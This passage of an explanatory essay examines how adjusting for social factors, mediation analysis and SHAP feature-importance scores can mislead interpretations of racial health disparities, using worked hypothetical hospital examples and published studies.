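When the researchers added social factors to the clinical ones, the ratio for deaths from prostate cancer itself fell from 1.16 to 1.10 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that Black men were not at increased risk, but the confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.24, so the data are also compatible with a risk up to 24% higher.

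Kaufman and colleagues find that residual confounding biases studies toward finding an independent effect of race. They consider it generally unwarranted to infer genetic differences from the racial differences that remain after adjustment. Medicine has already made this mistake in interpreting spirometer measurements. Horsfall and colleagues note that the Black mathematician Kelly Miller criticized the reasoning behind such "race trait" theories, but few in medicine listened.

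### How a neighborhood can absorb the effect of unequal treatment

Adjustment can also remove too much. Imagine two ZIP codes with 1,000 patients each. North is poor, and 90% of its patients are Black. South is well-off, and 10% of its patients are Black. Income has no effect on anyone's risk, but the hospital that serves North is badly run and understaffed, which raises the risk of death there from 2% to 4%.

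| | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Black patients (900 in North, 100 in South) | 3.8% |
| White patients (100 in North, 900 in South) | 2.2% |

The racial gap is 1.6 points. Adding each area's median income to the model removes the whole gap, because Black and white patients in the same ZIP code have the same risk. But doubling every income in North would not save any patients, while fixing the hospital would save about 20 lives in every 1,000 patients. An analyst who reported that neighborhood income fully explains the racial difference would therefore be wrong.

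Suppose instead that the two hospitals are equally good, but doctors at both undertreat Black patients, raising their risk from 2% to 4% wherever they live. A model with neighborhood income but not race would predict 3.8% for everyone in North and 2.2% for everyone in South. Its average predictions for Black and white patients would differ by 1.28 points, so neighborhood income would seem to account for 64% of a 2-point gap that it did not cause. Adding race to the model should correct this error, but the evidence would come from the few people who live where the other group predominates. Expected deaths would be two among the 100 white patients in North and four among the 100 Black patients in South. With so few deaths, the effect of race could easily be statistically insignificant, and a careless reader would conclude that it had disappeared.

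How much this happens depends on segregation and on the size of the areas. In Boston, Yang and colleagues found only weak correlations between Black race and county figures such as the share of households that receive food stamps. But in the Alabama COVID-19 study, most of the patients in areas short of health professionals were Black. Adding social inputs in that study removed much of the association between race and hospital stays. Either poverty or worse medical care in those areas could produce this result.

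*Associations Between Neighborhood-Level Racial Residential Segregation, Socioeconomic Factors, and Life Expectancy* reports that life expectancy is four years shorter in highly segregated neighborhoods, and that neighborhood socioeconomic factors account for only part of the difference. *The geography of American longevity* reports that the link between an area's racial make-up and its life expectancy weakens after socioeconomic adjustment but persists. It attributes the remaining link mainly to unmeasured parts of structural racism, such as discrimination in health care, jobs and housing.

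That is a more plausible reading than a genetic one, but both infer a cause from an unexplained remainder, and poor measurement of wealth would leave a remainder too. Both analyses also compare areas instead of people, so they can't show that the residents who lost years of life were the ones exposed to a given harm.

### What adjusting for social factors can mean

Some epidemiologists doubt that it makes sense to call race a cause. A cause is usually something one could change, at least in principle, and no experiment can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. The review *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that discrimination is easier to define as a cause. For example, researchers can send doctors descriptions of fictitious patients, assign each patient's race at random, and see whether the diagnosis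 or treatment changes.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, interpret the race coefficient in terms of changing social conditions rather than changing race. If a study adjusts for socioeconomic position in childhood, the coefficient can show how much of a racial inequality would remain if Black and white children had the same distribution of socioeconomic conditions.

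The earlier ZIP code example can illustrate this with one addition. Poverty still adds 2 points to anyone's risk, but undertreatment now adds 1 point for every Black patient. Black patients' average risk is 4.2%, white patients' is 2.8%, and the gap is 1.4 points. To see what equalizing poverty would do, keep Black patients' own risks and give them the white poverty rate of 40%:

2% + 1 point + 0.4 × 2 points = 3.8%

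- Gap that would close: 4.2 − 3.8 = 0.4 points
- Gap that would remain: 3.8 − 2.8 = 1.0 point

This answers a question that a government could act on, and it doesn't require imagining a patient changing race. VanderWeele and Robinson stress in *How to Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2014) that the timing of the social measurement matters. Adjusting for adult income asks what would happen if adult incomes were equal but childhoods stayed as unequal as they were. The national survey recorded its eight factors once, when participants were 44 years old on average. Read this way, the ratio of 1.00 means that the mortality gap would close if Black adults had the same jobs, incomes, insurance and marriages as white adults. Nobody knows how to equalize marriage, which accounts for 18% of the gap. There are many ways to equalize insurance, and they might have quite different effects.

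The interpretation depends on the strong assumption that, among people of the same race, nothing unmeasured affects both the social factor and the outcome. An unmeasured illness that makes people lose their jobs and later kills them would violate this assumption.

Mediation analysis, which Bundy and colleagues used to divide the gap among the eight factors, usually requires more. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a Louisiana study of race and air pollution, lists four assumptions. Three rule out unmeasured common causes of race and the outcome, of race and the social factor, and of the social factor and the outcome. The fourth is that race does not affect anything that influences both the social factor and the outcome. The Louisiana researchers found the fourth difficult to defend, given the long history of racial inequality. For example, segregation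 affects which children grow up next to a chemical plant, and those children may have damaged lungs, do worse at school and earn less. Part of the harm from the plant would then show up as an effect of income.

Researchers often adjust without saying which question they are asking. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues reviewed 836 empirical articles published in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 62% adjusted for race, socioeconomic position or both, and only about a third of those explained why.

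Experiments and policy changes give better evidence of cause than prediction does. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized experiment in which helping families move to a different neighborhood improved their physical health. Bundy and colleagues cite evidence that Medicaid expansion was associated with fewer deaths and smaller disparities in mortality. These findings support the claim that social conditions cause some of the racial difference in health, but they concern particular changes and don't measure how much of the whole gap improving social conditions would close.

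### Feature-importance scores

Machine learning papers often rank a model's inputs by importance, and readers can mistake the ranking for a list of causes. The most common method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), takes the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is, in effect, the average change in the prediction when that input is added, calculated over every possible order of adding the inputs.

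SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs. In the example of the badly run hospital, a model with neighborhood income predicts 4% for a patient in North, against an average of 3%. SHAP attributes the entire one-point difference to neighborhood income and would rank it as the most important input, although income has no effect on anyone in the example. It attributes nothing to the hospital because the hospital isn't in the model. If the developer had included both, the attribution would have depended on which one the fitted model happened to use, since the two carry the same information.

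Yeh and colleagues used SHAP to rank inputs in their study of heart failure patients in Florida. Financial constraint ranked second in the logistic regression for both types of heart failure. Yet in patients with preserved ejection fraction, the C statistic fell slightly when they added the group of individual factors that includes financial constraint. An input can rank high without improving prediction because SHAP measures how much the model uses it, even if other inputs carry the same information.

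The researchers also used an algorithm to look for causes. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are unrelated when others are held constant. The pattern of remaining links sometimes implies which of two linked variables affects the other. Using this method, they found that financial constraint was causally related to readmission or death, directly or indirectly, in both types of heart failure.

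In its standard form, this kind of algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables, but hospital records leave out a lot, including wealth. The financial data came from clinical notes, and clinicians may mention money more often when patients are doing badly. Yeh and colleagues call the graph exploratory. It can suggest what to test, but it isn't evidence that relieving financial strain would prevent readmissions. A trial of financial help could provide that evidence.

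### Acting on social data without knowing the cause

Social data can still be useful to a hospital. A hospital can arrange rides for patients who lack cars without knowing how much of the racial gap in mortality comes from transport. Yang and colleagues cite a primary care study in which patients with more social risk factors were less likely to get mammograms and vaccinations, a pattern that race and sex alone would not have revealed.

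The hospital still needs evidence that its help works. In the example of North and South, a model that includes neighborhood income would correctly direct extra attention to patients in North, but a program that gave them money would fail. A prediction can show where a problem is, but someone still has to find out what it is.

Tang and colleagues argue that research on fair algorithms has focused on discrimination by race, sex and similar attributes and has neglected structural injustice, in which institutions and places perpetuate past wrongs even after overt prejudice has declined. They want researchers to measure structural injustice through social determinants before trying to correct anything.

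Their definition is narrower than the usual one. A social determinant must describe a place, institution or policy, so a patient's own income would not count. It must also be a condition that social forces have shaped. School funding and air quality qualify, but a ZIP code doesn't, because it is only a label for an area, and "one cannot improve a zip code". This test is useful for the studies in which a deprivation index or a county name improved a model. The next step would be to find out which local conditions the index or name stands for, and whether anyone can change them.

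In a simplified model of college admissions with a rich region and a poor one, minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region. Corrections based only on race can introduce new structural injustice. For instance, the help could go mainly to minority applicants from the rich region, who were better prepared to begin with.

That analysis assumes that race is unrelated to preparation among applicants from the same region. The equivalent assumption often fails for health. For example, the young Black and Hispanic members of Kaiser Permanente had very different heart risks despite living in equally deprived areas. A hospital that audited its care only by neighborhood would miss such a difference, so it would need to record both race and social conditions.

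Tang and colleagues also point out that most of the causal methods described above assume that changing one person's circumstances does not affect anyone else's. But if enough families in a neighborhood earn more, the schools, shops and clinics that their neighbors use change too. Estimates from comparing individuals could therefore understate what a large program would achieve, or overstate it if rising rents pushed out poorer residents.
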